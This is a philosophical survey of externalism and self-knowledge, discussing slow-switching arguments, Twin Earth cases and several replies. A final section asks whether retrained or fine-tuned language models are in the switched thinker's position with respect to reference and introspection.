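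Brueckner objected in 1999 that the informed Oscar may lack only comparative knowledge of content, and Falvey and Owens had already given up the claim that thinkers have such knowledge. Goldberg stressed that his principle covers only cases in which the rival interpretation is relevant and the thinker recognises it. In such cases, even someone who requires a knower to rule out only relevant alternatives must require Oscar to rule out the Twin Earth interpretation. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

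Goldberg is right that this Oscar's trouble is not simply a failure to compare two thoughts, since he is wondering about one thought and need not have another in mind. But it is hard to say what he should stop believing. When Henry hears about the barn facades, he should stop believing that he is looking at a barn, because he may well be wrong. Oscar can work out that his judgment is true on either planet, so the news gives him no reason to withdraw it. The news does give him reason to drop a different belief, that his word "water" has always meant the same thing, and this favours Brueckner.

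The principle also seems too strong for some words. A man wakes in hospital knowing only that it is Monday or Tuesday, looks out of the window and says, "It's sunny today." On a common view of "today", he has said something about Monday if it is Monday, and about Tuesday if it is Tuesday. He recognises both interpretations and can't decide between them. Yet most people would say that he knows what he has said and doesn't know what day it is. Goldberg could answer that every competent speaker knows the rule for finding the day "today" refers to, whereas Oscar needed a friend to tell him how his word "water" had shifted. So the example shows that the principle needs some restriction, though it doesn't refute the principle for words like "water".

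Goldberg's conclusion concerned people who are taking certain sceptical possibilities seriously, as Descartes did. He did not claim that externalism rules out all armchair self-knowledge. Goldberg (2000), in *Externalism and authoritative knowledge of content*, also argued that correctly ascribing a present thought to oneself is not the same as knowing its content. If so, a compatibilist who explains only why Oscar's self-ascriptions are correct has not yet explained how Oscar knows what he is thinking. Anyone who draws this distinction needs to explain what the further knowledge consists in.

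### Knowing what and knowing that

Dretske, an externalist, held that introspection tells people *what* they think but not *that* they think it. He was answering the argument that externalists could deduce facts about their surroundings from their thoughts. In a 2003 essay on externalism and self-knowledge, he illustrates his view with a gauge that measures some quantity Q. The pointer is at 5 on a scale labelled "Value of Q". Someone adds a second label, "Value that Q is represented as having". If the gauge is faulty, its reading may be wrong under the first label but not under the second, because the gauge represents Q as 5 by pointing at 5.

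But nothing about the pointer shows that the gauge represents anything. Whether it does depends on what its makers built it for. A physically identical object made as a paperweight could also have its pointer at 5. So the gauge carries information about how it represents Q but not about whether it represents Q at all. Dretske thought that minds are similar, because a brain state represents something only if it has the right function, which depends partly on its history. He was tempted to say that he knew he had thoughts at all because his mother had told him.

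Many people told Dretske that they found this unintelligible. He tries to answer them in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, starting with Suzy, a three-year-old who doesn't yet have the concept of belief. To find out whether Suzy thinks the dog is loose, you can ask her, "Is the dog loose?" Her answer is an excellent guide to what she believes. Critics reply that Suzy knows only what she would tell her mother, and doesn't know it *as* something she thinks. Dretske concedes this and turns to an adult.

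Clyde's friend Harold telephones to say that he is going on holiday. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers often call him and imitate Harold perfectly. Clyde therefore doesn't know that the caller is Harold, but he heard every word, and Dretske thinks he knows what Harold said. Some critics object that Clyde knows only what *the caller* said. So in the final version Clyde traces the call to a telephone that only Harold can use. He now knows what Harold said from listening, and that it was Harold from tracing the call. Dretske suggests that people might likewise know the content of a thought by introspection and learn in some other way that they are thinking it.

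He doesn't need his denial of closure here. Someone who knows what she thinks may always know that she thinks it, as long as she doesn't know both by the same method. He also claims to have shown only that the view is intelligible, not that it is true.

As Roche and Roche explain Dretske's view in *Authority without privilege*, a woman can know by introspection that she thinks that it is snowing rather than that it is raining, but not that she *thinks* it is snowing rather than hopes or fears that it is. They object that Dretske's argument for the second claim undermines the first. He argued that awareness of a proposition can't show someone that she thinks it, because propositions may be false and so indicate nothing. But if propositions indicate nothing, awareness of one can't show her that she thinks it rather than some other proposition either. *I'm not a Zombie* objects instead that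 the sceptical half of Dretske's view depends on his theory of knowledge as well as on externalism.

Even if these objections fail, Dretske's distinction does little to help Oscar. When the gauge's pointer is at 5, its position rules out that the gauge represents Q as 4 or 6. But a physically identical gauge, built to measure another quantity, R, would represent R as 5 with its pointer in the same position. Nothing about the pointer distinguishes representing Q as 5 from representing R as 5, just as nothing about it distinguishes a gauge from a paperweight. Water and twater correspond to Q and R. If introspection can't show Oscar that he is thinking, because that depends on facts outside him, then for the same reason it seems unable to show him that he is thinking about water rather than twater.

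We can change Clyde's case in the same way. Suppose he gets a text message that reads "Chicory is cheap this week", and he knows that it comes from either a Briton or an American. Britons and Americans use "chicory" for different plants, so he knows which words the sender used but not, it seems, what the sender said. This conclusion relies on Goldberg's principle, which is very plausible here. But Clyde has to interpret someone else's words, and it is much less clear that Oscar has to interpret his own.

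### Knowing for a purpose

T. Parent proposes that whether one knows what one is thinking depends on the purpose at hand, an idea he takes from Steven Boër and William Lycan's 1986 book *Knowing Who*. A woman may know who her new neighbour is well enough to return a misdelivered parcel, but not well enough to give him a character reference. There may be no further question of whether she *really* knows who he is.

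Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, argues that accounts like Burge's show at best that a person can know she is thinking that "water is wet". They don't yet show that she knows *what* she is thinking, which is what the slow-switching argument is about. He reports that by 2006 Goldberg himself was trying to show that externalists could have knowledge of content that survives sceptical doubts, but he thinks Goldberg's attempt has the same gap. To fill it, Parent argues that, for at least some purposes, a person can know what she is thinking even when the possibility of XYZ is relevant. He adds that knowing one's thought is about water doesn't require knowing that water exists.

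On this view, whether the informed Oscar knows what he was thinking depends on the question. He knows whether he was thinking about water or gin, which a waiter might ask, but not which planet's liquid he had in mind, which a chemist might ask. Goldberg's principle then seems right about the chemist's question and wrong about the waiter's. This also explains why the two sides find it so hard to agree, since compatibilists keep answering the waiter's question when incompatibilists are asking the chemist's.

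An incompatibilist may say that this concedes his case, because he claimed only that Oscar lacks knowledge when the purpose is to tell the two liquids apart. But he also wanted to show that externalism takes away something people ordinarily have, and hardly anyone ordinarily needs to tell water from XYZ. He would have to find an everyday purpose for which Oscar's knowledge is inadequate. Reasoning is the best candidate, since a person who reasons with two thoughts needs to know whether they are about the same thing.

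### Evans's requirement

Gareth Evans thought that telling things apart matters before any question of knowledge arises. Yi quotes his 1982 book, which develops a remark of Bertrand Russell's into the requirement that anyone who makes a judgment about an object must have "a capacity to distinguish the object of his judgment from all other things".

Yi shows that a thinker can pick out the object of her thought, as Evans requires, without being able to tell the thought from its twin. This blocks a compatibilist argument that if nobody can think about a thing without being able to distinguish it from everything else, then Oscar, who is thinking about water, must have the ability that the incompatibilist says he lacks. In Yi's example, an observer watches a flying saucer and thinks, "That moves fast." An identical craft takes its place without her noticing, and she thinks the same words again.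 Each time, she sees the craft and can locate it in the sky, so she satisfies Evans's requirement. But she takes herself to have had the same thought twice, when she has had thoughts about two different objects.

An incompatibilist might try to extend the requirement from objects to thoughts, as follows:

1. If someone judges that she is thinking that *p*, she can tell this judgment, from the armchair, from any relevant alternative judgment that she is thinking that *q*.
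2. If someone knows from the armchair that she is thinking that *p*, she judges that she is.
3. So if she can't tell the two judgments apart from the armchair, she doesn't know from the armchair that she is thinking that *p*.

The second premise is hard to deny, and the conclusion is a version of the discrimination requirement. Yi challenges the first premise by changing the story. The observer now sees only one saucer, but its duplicate is nearby and could easily have been in its place. She judges, "I am thinking that that moves fast." Her judgment is about a thought of the saucer she sees. If she had seen the duplicate, she would have made a different judgment, and she can't tell the two judgments apart. She has still made the first one, so the first premise is false.

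This is convincing, since a person can plainly have a thought about her own thought without being able to tell it from every relevant twin. But the discrimination requirement might still be true for some other reason, so Yi also argues that the observer *knows* what she is thinking. His reason is that she uses "that" without taking the saucer to be anything in particular. A father who sees a distant runner win a race and shouts "That's my girl!" may have picked the wrong child. The observer can't make this kind of mistake, because she isn't identifying the saucer with anything she has met before. If she understands this about her use of "that", she can be sure her judgment is true. Yi says the same about Sally, his switched traveller, if she is an expert on Burge.

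His second argument is weaker. Knowing that a judgment must be true is not the same as knowing its content, which is why Parent thought Burge's account was incomplete. Oscar's use of "water" also resembles the father's shout more than the observer's "that". Oscar takes the word to stand for the stuff he has known all his life, and if someone has switched him, he is wrong.

Yi's answer to a similar objection helps a little here. Sydney Shoemaker described a salesman who puts his hand on a tie he can't see, takes it for the red one he put there earlier, and says, "This one is red." Yi replies that the salesman intends to refer to the tie he is touching, which can't go wrong, and also intends to refer to the tie he put there earlier, which can. Oscar too might mean both the liquid his word now stands for and the liquid he drank as a boy, and be mistaken only about the second. But Oscar's relation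 to a kind of liquid depends on years of drinking it and talking about it, so it is less simple than the salesman's relation to the tie he is touching.

### Whether people recognise their thoughts

A person has to recognise the saucer, the barn and Harold's voice. In *Externalism and Self-Knowledge: Content, Use, and Expression*, Dorit Bar-On argues that sceptics about content assume people know their thoughts in the same way, by noticing features that mark a thought as having one content rather than another. Boghossian's example of look-alike coins depends on this assumption. If people have to recognise their thoughts, and two thoughts with different contents can seem the same to the person thinking them, then any thought might have a different content from the one the person takes it to have.

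Bar-On points out that this worry does not depend on externalism. People misjudge many things that happen entirely inside them. For example, someone with diabetes may mistake a change in blood pressure for a change in insulin. So a philosopher who locates all content in the head must also explain why people don't misjudge their thoughts in the same way.

Her alternative begins with a different kind of self-knowledge. If I see a balance of $500 on a bank clerk's screen and take it for mine, I may be right that someone has $500 but wrong that I do. If I judge in the ordinary way that I am sitting down, I can't make this kind of mistake, because I haven't first noticed that someone is sitting down and then worked out that it is me. Asking me to rule out that it is my identical twin would be beside the point. Philosophers call such judgments immune to error through misidentification. These judgments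 may still be false, but many of them are knowledge.

Bar-On proposes that ordinary statements about one's own mind have a similar immunity with respect to their content. A woman who concludes in therapy that she is annoyed with her neighbour has had to work out who she is annoyed with, and she may have picked the wrong person. When she simply says "I'm so annoyed with my neighbour", she is giving voice to her annoyance, without first detecting it and then identifying its object. Likewise, someone who says "I'm hoping there's water in the glass" uses the content just as she would if she exclaimed, "If only there was water in the glass!" Burge's self-verifying judgments are a special case of such statements. Others can be false, but not because the speaker has mistaken one content for another. Bar-On's account therefore covers hopes and fears, which Burge's guarantee did not.

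A critic may say that people who are only voicing their thoughts don't *know* anything about them. Bar-On replies that a person who says she is hoping for water also holds it true that she is, and is entitled by default to hold it true. Since the person never relied on distinguishing one content from another, the possibility of a different content does not undermine her entitlement.

The informed Oscar is a good test of this reply, because new information can sometimes destroy such an immunity. If a surgeon tells me that she has connected my nerves to my twin's legs, I can sensibly wonder, "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?" To be in the same position, Oscar would have to wonder, "I am thinking something, but is it that water is wet?" But he would be using "water" with whatever content it now has, so the answer would be yes. He can raise a real doubt only about his word, for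 example by asking which planet's liquid it stands for. So the friend's news doesn't undermine his self-ascription the way the surgeon's news undermines mine. An incompatibilist can insist that he meant ignorance about the word, but then he must explain why a person has to interpret his own words before he can know what he is using them to think.

### Transparency and reasoning

Bar-On's account deals with one thought at a time. Boghossian has argued that externalism causes problems when people put thoughts together. He divides the principle of transparency into two claims: that a thinker can always tell by introspection when two of his present thoughts involve the same concept, and that he can always tell when they involve different ones.

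Either claim can fail without the other. Saul Kripke's character Peter hears Paderewski play and concludes that he is a great pianist. Later he attends a rally held by a prime minister called Paderewski. Peter believes that no politician could be a great musician, so he concludes that this man is not a great pianist. The pianist and the prime minister are the same man. On the theory that a name means only the person it stands for, Peter has contradicted himself, and he could not discover this by reflection.

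A switched traveller who has both concepts makes the opposite mistake. Boghossian imagines him reasoning:

1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

On Twin Earth, his first premise may be about twater and his second, a memory from Earth, about water. This is the unnoticeable slip that Ludlow described. Boghossian sees a paradox in this, because each of the following claims is attractive but they can't all be true:

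- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by introspection alone.
- The traveller can't.
- The traveller is fully rational.

The first claim matters because philosophers want to distinguish lacking information from mishandling it. If someone secretly moved your brain to a vat tonight, you would have many false beliefs tomorrow, but you would not have become irrational. On a traditional view that goes back to Frege, people who contradict themselves in simple cases have mishandled their information. This view makes sense only if they could have found the contradiction by thinking. If finding it would have required empirical investigation, such as chemical analysis, the distinction between ignorance and irrationality may not hold.

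Philosophers have tried giving up each of the claims. Michael Tye at first denied that the traveller would have both concepts. Burge accepts that the traveller would have both, but holds that memory preserves the right concept during reasoning and so keeps the traveller's inferences free of such fallacies. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria accept that the traveller is not rational, because they think being rational, like being moral, can be a matter of luck. Mark Sainsbury and Tye later rejected the first claim, arguing that a person can be rational despite such a fallacy if it is reasonable for him to treat his two uses of "water" as uses of one concept.

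Boghossian doubts that anyone can explain this last proposal. If treating two uses as the same means believing that they express the same concept, then only people with the concept of a concept could do it, and the question of sameness would arise again for the concepts in that belief. If it only means behaving as though the argument were valid, then careless people do that too. His example of such carelessness is an American pundit who said that he had been on welfare and food stamps and no one had helped him.

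The obvious reply is that the pundit could have noticed his mistake by thinking about it, while the traveller could not. Boghossian answers that this assumes the disputed claim that it makes sense for concepts to differ in ways a thinker can't detect. But anyone who accepts slow switching with two concepts has already accepted that concepts can differ in this way. Such an externalist has to admit that a careful person may be unable to check a three-line argument by reflection alone. That is a real loss, and it gives Parent's account an example of an everyday purpose for which Oscar's knowledge is too poor. It does not follow that Oscar is ignorant of each thought as he has it.

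The informed Oscar reasons better in one respect. He knows that "water" may have changed its meaning, so he will hesitate over the argument about Pavarotti, which the uninformed Oscar accepts at once. If Goldberg is right, learning this makes Oscar a more careful reasoner but also deprives him of knowledge of his thoughts. It seems more natural to say that he has learned something about his words and lost only some misplaced confidence in his ability to compare the thoughts he expresses with them.

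### Whether rival theories do better

Incompatibilists often treat these difficulties as reasons to prefer individualism, the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Henry Jackman argues that individualists face worse versions of the same difficulties. He uses the example of Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert and who accepts his doctor's correction and admits that he was wrong about his thigh. Externalists hold that Bert's concept has stayed the same, while individualists typically say that it has changed. On their view, before the visit Bert had a broader concept, which Jackman calls "tharthritis", and his belief about his thigh was true.

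If so, Bert now misreports his earlier thought. If someone had asked him after the visit whether he had recently been using a different concept, he would have said no. He has forgotten nothing, so an individualist who accepts Boghossian's reasoning about memory should conclude that Bert never knew what he was thinking. People defer to experts about most of their words, so on this view such changes of concept are far more common than moves between planets. And if twin thoughts are relevant wherever switches are common, then the concepts we might acquire from experts are relevant alternatives even when nobody has corrected us.

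Jackman also thinks externalists must accept fewer switches than their critics suppose. Keith Butler argued that a cola drinker who travels between Europe and America would acquire two concepts without noticing, because the recipes differ slightly. Jackman replies that the name of a cola stands for whatever a certain company makes, not for a chemical kind, so both recipes count. He adds that an externalist can explain a switched thinker's mistake by the thinker's ignorance of his surroundings. Bert is not ignorant of any such fact about his surroundings, so an individualist has to say that Bert is simply wrong about his own mind.

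The comparison is good but not exact, because Bert could discover by reflection alone that something has changed. He remembers that he used to apply "arthritis" to his thigh and that he stopped when the doctor corrected him. If he thought about this long enough, guided by an individualist's theory of concepts, he might conclude that he had been using a broader concept. Oscar has no such clue, because he applied "water" in the same way before and after each move. An individualist can therefore say that Bert was hasty, whereas Oscar could not have discovered his mistake however long he reflected.

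That reply works best for concepts that show up in how a person is disposed to use a word. It helps individualists less if they identify content with a thought's whole causal role. Jackman notes that on some such theories a concept may change whenever any belief involving it changes. A person would then have a new concept of arthritis after reading a leaflet about it, and would have little hope of keeping track of such changes.

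A perfect parallel between the two theories would not show that Oscar knows what he is thinking, since both might leave people ignorant of their own thoughts. But the discrimination argument would no longer count against externalism in particular. If people do know what they are thinking, and no plausible theory of content allows them to tell every thought from its relevant twins, then rejecting externalism would not preserve their self-knowledge, and the discrimination requirement would be the premise to give up.

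## Whether a retrained model is in the switched thinker's position

Oscar's thoughts get new contents because somebody moves him to a place where people use "water" for a different liquid. Something similar might happen to a language model, a program that learns from a huge collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Engineers often train a finished model further on a smaller collection of text. This step, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a word in the model's output stands for one thing before fine-tuning and another afterwards, the model might keep printing the same sentence about what it is thinking, even though the sentence's content has changed.

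The comparison with Oscar rests on three assumptions that philosophers dispute: that a model's words or internal states have content, that this content depends partly on the causal history of the text the model learned from, and that the model can know things.

### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use externalism to argue that a model's words could refer to things. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends a friend the same sentence. Luke's message is false, since Gödel proved the theorem, but it is about Peano, whereas the ants' tracks are not about anyone. Luke has no other information about Peano. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name traces back to him. The words in a model's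 training text have the same history, so a model might refer to Peano, or to apples, without any contact with either.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. Perhaps membership requires an intention to use words as other people do, though a small child can have such an intention without being able to describe it. They leave open whether models have one. Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned to write messages on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". That is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, but Izzy has a human mind, so the example does not settle whether a model has the intention.

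Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history is not enough to explain what it refers to. To explain why "water" refers to one thing rather than another, we need something true of only the first. History can explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in how people on Earth came to use it, but not why it refers to water rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present wherever water was. Appealing to chemists doesn't help much, because what they count as water varies with the experiment. Ostertag follows Saul Kripke in holding that speakers must intend to use a name as the person they got it from did, and he doubts that models have such intentions. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models do have them, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers.

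Ostertag's objection leaves the contrast between water and twater intact. If a model's word "water" refers to anything, its history can still explain why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ. The discrimination argument needs only a difference of that kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words refer at all. The same string can express many contents, they argue, and only the speaker's intentions can select one. In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it may also be the luggage space of a car, so "There is something in the boot" has no definite meaning until a speaker means one or the other. On their view, models learn only which strings tend to occur together. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket. This last point is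 weakened by the fact that in current models the fixed vector is only a starting point. Later stages of the computation adjust it to the surrounding text, so "bat" near "cave" and "bat" near "wicket" produce different internal states. This gives the model a way to distinguish the two uses, though it doesn't give it intentions.

On a middle position, much of a model's output could have meaning derived from earlier text even if the model has no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page fell into the machine by accident. New sentences can inherit meaning too, as when a simple program that swaps names turns a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. This account has difficulty with a model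 that invents a name for something new, since no earlier text used the name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald take such cases as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, provided that having beliefs and intentions is a matter of behaving in ways that such states would explain well.

A retrained model is parallel to Oscar only if it has thoughts that it could know or fail to know. Producing words that refer is not enough, because their meaning may be derivative. A photocopy of Oscar's diary may contain the words "I am thinking that water is wet", but the photocopier has no thoughts.

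The assumption about history also has rivals. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explores the idea that a model represents part of the world because relations among its internal states match relations among things in that part of the world. If such a match were all that fixed content, a structure that fitted water would fit twater equally well, and the model would not have separate water and twater thoughts to confuse. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), history does matter, because Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière require both a suitable causal relation between internal states and the world and a history of selection that gives those states the function of carrying information about it.

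It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to *know* something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions to language models. One requires a model to believe everything that follows from what it knows, so a model that knew it was thinking about water would have to believe that it was not thinking about twater. Another requires this only for relevant consequences, which leaves room for the reply that twin thoughts are usually irrelevant. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) credits models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists in performing well on many tasks, and distinguishes it from the "worldly" knowledge that people have when they grasp how things are. Two models that perform identically have the same instrumental knowledge whatever liquids their words stand for, so the discrimination argument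 matters for models only if they can have a richer kind of knowledge.

### Three ways to change what a word stands for

Suppose that models do have thoughts, and that the contents of those thoughts depend on history. There are then at least three possible counterparts to Oscar's case, all of them invented illustrations:

1. **Twin corpora.** Earth and Twin Earth produce collections of text that match word for word. Engineers on each planet train a model on their own collection, using the same program and the same random choices, and get identical weights.
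2. **Fine-tuning.** A model learns from American text. Engineers then fine-tune it on British text until "chicory" and "endive" exchange references, as they do between the two countries.
3. **New users.** A model learns from American text, and its weights never change again. British users gradually replace its American ones.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a case very close to the twin corpora. He imagines beings that can think and exchange text but have no other senses. Two of them could be physically identical, but if one were on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, their word "water" would refer to different liquids. He says that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their surroundings could not affect what they refer to in the same way, though he does not claim that they think.

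No examination of the weights could distinguish these two models. Let *W*₁ be the weights of the Earth model and *W*₂ those of its twin. Since *W*₁ = *W*₂, any fixed test *f* gives the same result for both on any input *x*:

*f*(*W*₁, *x*) = *f*(*W*₂, *x*)

The two models are more alike than Oscar and his double, whose bodies contain different liquids. But the text collections would have to date from before anyone had analysed the local liquid, because a single chemistry book giving its formula would make them differ. Nobody has switched either model, so the two correspond to Oscar and his double, not to Oscar before and after his move.

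Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case to argue against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English ones, a model would plausibly learn the same weights from them. They conclude that a model's output does not depend on whether its training text is intelligible, although Lederman and Mahowald's account requires that it does. But English* text is intelligible to its speakers, so the example changes what the text means without making it meaningless. An externalist should expect two models with the same weights to differ in content if their training texts differ in meaning.

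Accounts of reference disagree about the third case. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a word's history of use, not the way a network computes with it, determines what the word is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote Cappelen and Dever's principle that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of information it received in training. By that principle, new users do not change what the model's words denote. Lederman and Mahowald, however, count the user's prompt as part of the text from which a model's output gets its meaning. If a cook in Leeds asks how to prepare endive and the model takes the word from her prompt, then from the first day its answer may be about the plant she calls endive.

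If a cook in Chicago types the same question, the model performs the same computation, apart from any random choices. It has no way to tell the British content from the American one, though a British spelling might give it a clue. Oscar has a similar inability, but unlike Oscar, a model with fixed weights and no separate memory keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a switch requires the thinker to adopt new samples, as Heal suggested, a change of users may not be enough.

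### Why fine-tuning differs from Oscar's move

The thought experiment stipulates that Oscar can detect no difference between water and twater. Fine-tuning, however, leaves differences inside the model. British cooks use "endive" in different recipes and describe different leaves, so a model can learn their usage only if its weights change. Something that responded to those changes could in principle distinguish the two variants. The inability premise is therefore an empirical claim about a particular model, and it may be false.

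On Cappelen and Dever's view, the altered weights can be evidence that the word stands for the British plant, but they do not make it so. This evidence is also hard to read, because the same fine-tuning changes how the model spells "colour" and what it says about football. A detector would have to find the changes that go with the plant. And while the model is running, it has only its present weights, with nothing to compare them to.

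An engineer who kept both versions could compare them and tell the model the result. The model would then learn something about itself without anyone examining a plant, but it would learn it much as a patient learns from a brain scan, which is not what people usually mean by introspection.

It is also unclear when the reference changes. Suppose the American text contains "endive" 9,000 times and the British text adds 1,000 more uses. The American plant is still the source of 90 per cent of the uses, but the British text came last, and the model's answers about endive may already all fit the British plant. Those answers are false claims about the American plant if the dominant source is the most frequent one, but true claims about the British plant if it is whatever mainly shapes the model's present use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a related problem about the name "Muhammad", which millions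 of people share. Either the name has no dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score.

Other theories would put the change at a different point. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it would come when fine-tuning gave the model's internal states a new function. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the intentions of designers. If those intentions alone determined reference, it might change as soon as the engineers set out to build a British model. In practice, most large models learn from British and American text together. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this may leave some of its words without a definite reference. They think the same happens to people on a smaller scale.

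Suppose nevertheless that the change is complete, and that the model judges, "I am thinking that endive is bitter." The main replies to the discrimination argument apply as follows:

- **Burge.** If the judgment contains the thought it is about, it is true after fine-tuning, and the corresponding judgment was true before.
- **Falvey and Owens.** The model can know the content of this thought without knowing whether its earlier "endive" thoughts had the same content. Unlike Oscar's, its ignorance might yield to an examination of its insides.
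- **Dretske.** The model has a conclusive reason for its judgment if it would have been in a different internal state while thinking about the other plant. Fine-tuning can provide that difference, whereas the twin corpora cannot.
- **Reliabilists.** The judgment can be knowledge if the thought reliably causes it and passes on its content. But fine-tuning may alter a thought without suitably altering the mechanism that reports it.
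- **Warfield.** The model has to rule out the American content only if that content is a relevant alternative.

On the reliabilist reply, a retrained model faces a danger that Oscar does not. His move does not alter his brain, and his judgments about his thoughts change along with the thoughts. Fine-tuning directly changes the model's internal workings and could damage the connection between a state and the model's report of it. A retrained model may therefore be better able than Oscar to detect a change of content, but also more likely to be wrong about itself.

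### Relevant alternatives for a model

Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from before the fine-tuning seems the most obvious relevant alternative, since it is a real version of the model that used "endive" for the other plant. But having existed in the past does not by itself make an alternative relevant. A checkpoint that nobody will run again resembles the barn facade in Goldman's question, which once stood in a field and is now gone. If a company still sends half its requests to the old version, it is more like a facade standing beside the road.

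An old checkpoint can also matter because it can affect what the new model reports about itself. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training a model on records of its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the model may describe how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now.

A sibling is a model fine-tuned differently from the same starting weights, perhaps for American supermarkets. Whether its content is relevant depends on how easily the sibling could have been running in place of the British model. If a program assigns each request to one of the two models at random, the sibling's content is relevant on almost any account. If the sibling runs only on a locked computer at another company, its content probably isn't relevant.

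For Warfield, the mere possibility of training a variant no more threatens a model's knowledge than the possibility of Twin Earth threatens Ruth's. A cancelled plan to train one is harder to classify. If the engineers intended to fine-tune on American text and changed their minds last night, the model could easily have had the other content, so that alternative is relevant by Dretske's test. By Stine's test, it is relevant only if there is a reason to think the model actually has that content, and there may be none once we know from the records which text the engineers used.

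All this assumes that the variant would have been the same thinker. Oscar is one man on both planets, but it is less clear what "I" refers to in a model's output. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, distinguish several candidates, including the weights, one running process and the whole family of related models. If "I" refers to an exact set of weights, any retraining produces a different individual. The American version's thoughts were then never this model's, and the two versions are like Oscar and his double. If "I" refers to the family, the same thinker survives retraining, as Oscar survives his move.

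An incompatibilist might use the first answer to compare the variant with Trudy, whose presence would have made Sam's belief false. But if the American model had been running, the British model would have formed no beliefs at all, and so no false belief about its own thought. An outside observer would still have to rule out the American model to know which plant the answer on her screen was about, but her ignorance would not show that either model was ignorant of its own thoughts.

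### "By 'endive' I mean endive"

A user who is unsure which plant a model means by "endive" may ask it. Suppose it replies, "By 'endive' I mean endive." The sentence mentions the word and then uses it. If both occurrences have the same content, the sentence is true whatever that content is. The American version could have given the same answer, and it would have been just as true.

The answer therefore doesn't help the user, who wanted to know which of two plants the model had in mind. The sentence would be true in either case. A greengrocer who answered the same question by repeating "endive" would also be right, but the customer would want him to point to the plant he meant.

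The sentence resembles Burge's self-verifying judgments because what it contains makes it true. But a sentence can contain a word without anyone thinking the corresponding thought. For example, a printed sign that reads "On this stall, 'endive' means endive" is also true. So the model's answer is not evidence that it has examined its state, or even that it has such a state.

The guarantee also fails if the two occurrences get their reference from different sources. For example, a model that learned from American text might be talking to a cook in Leeds. The first "endive" in its sentence might mention the word as the model used it in an earlier answer, where its reference came from training, while the second takes its reference from the cook's latest question. If Lederman and Mahowald are right to count prompts as sources, the sentence could then misidentify one plant as the other. Oscar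 makes a similar mistake when he uses the wrong one of his two concepts to report a thought he had a moment ago.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes reports that are true only because they contain the thought they describe. Suppose someone stimulates the parts of a model that drive it to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may answer, "I am thinking about love." The paper counts this as awareness only if the model registered the fact about its own state before or while making the report, rather than merely putting the impulse into words. For Burge, such containment was enough for the simplest kind of self-knowledge, but his question was different. He was explaining how a thinker could be right about a thought without observing it, whereas someone studying a model wants to know whether its report depends on anything beyond the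 words it was already going to produce.

Now suppose the model outputs, "When I wrote that recipe, I had the curly-leaved plant in mind." This sentence doesn't contain the state it reports. The model could output it even if the recipe had come from a state that represented the other plant, or from no such state. Making the report doesn't ensure that it is true, so something else has to connect it to the state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. For the report to be knowledge, a reliabilist will also want the link to be reliable. If the model would produce the same words whichever plant the state represented, a true report would be a matter of luck.

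*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions the objection that introspection requires privileged self-access and not just a causal link. Gertler's case of Nick and Nora raised the same issue. An engineer could build a program like Nora's device that reads a model's states and describes them better than the model does. That might show that the model lacks privileged access to its states, but not that it doesn't know them, because one person's knowledge of a fact doesn't become worse when somebody else knows it better.

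### What a model could know after hearing of its retraining

Suppose the fine-tuned model's instructions state that engineers have retrained it and that "endive" may have changed its reference, but don't specify which text the engineers used. The model is then in the informed Oscar's position, and by Goldberg's principle it does not know from the armchair what it is thinking when it thinks that endive is bitter.

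If the retrained model can know anything about its thoughts, it could know that this one is about a plant, not gin. It could also know that "By 'endive' I mean endive" is true on either interpretation, as long as the word has the same content throughout the sentence. And it would have learned not to trust an argument that combines a sentence from an old transcript with one it has just written, since "endive" may refer to a different plant in each.

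Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in a window and doesn't know whether the speaker meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment. She can pass the remark on by saying, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," but she plausibly doesn't know what she has reported. If the retrained model uses "endive" only for whatever its sources meant, it is in much the same position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people rarely use ambiguous words in this way, whereas on some externalist accounts the meaning of a model's words would always depend on its sources.

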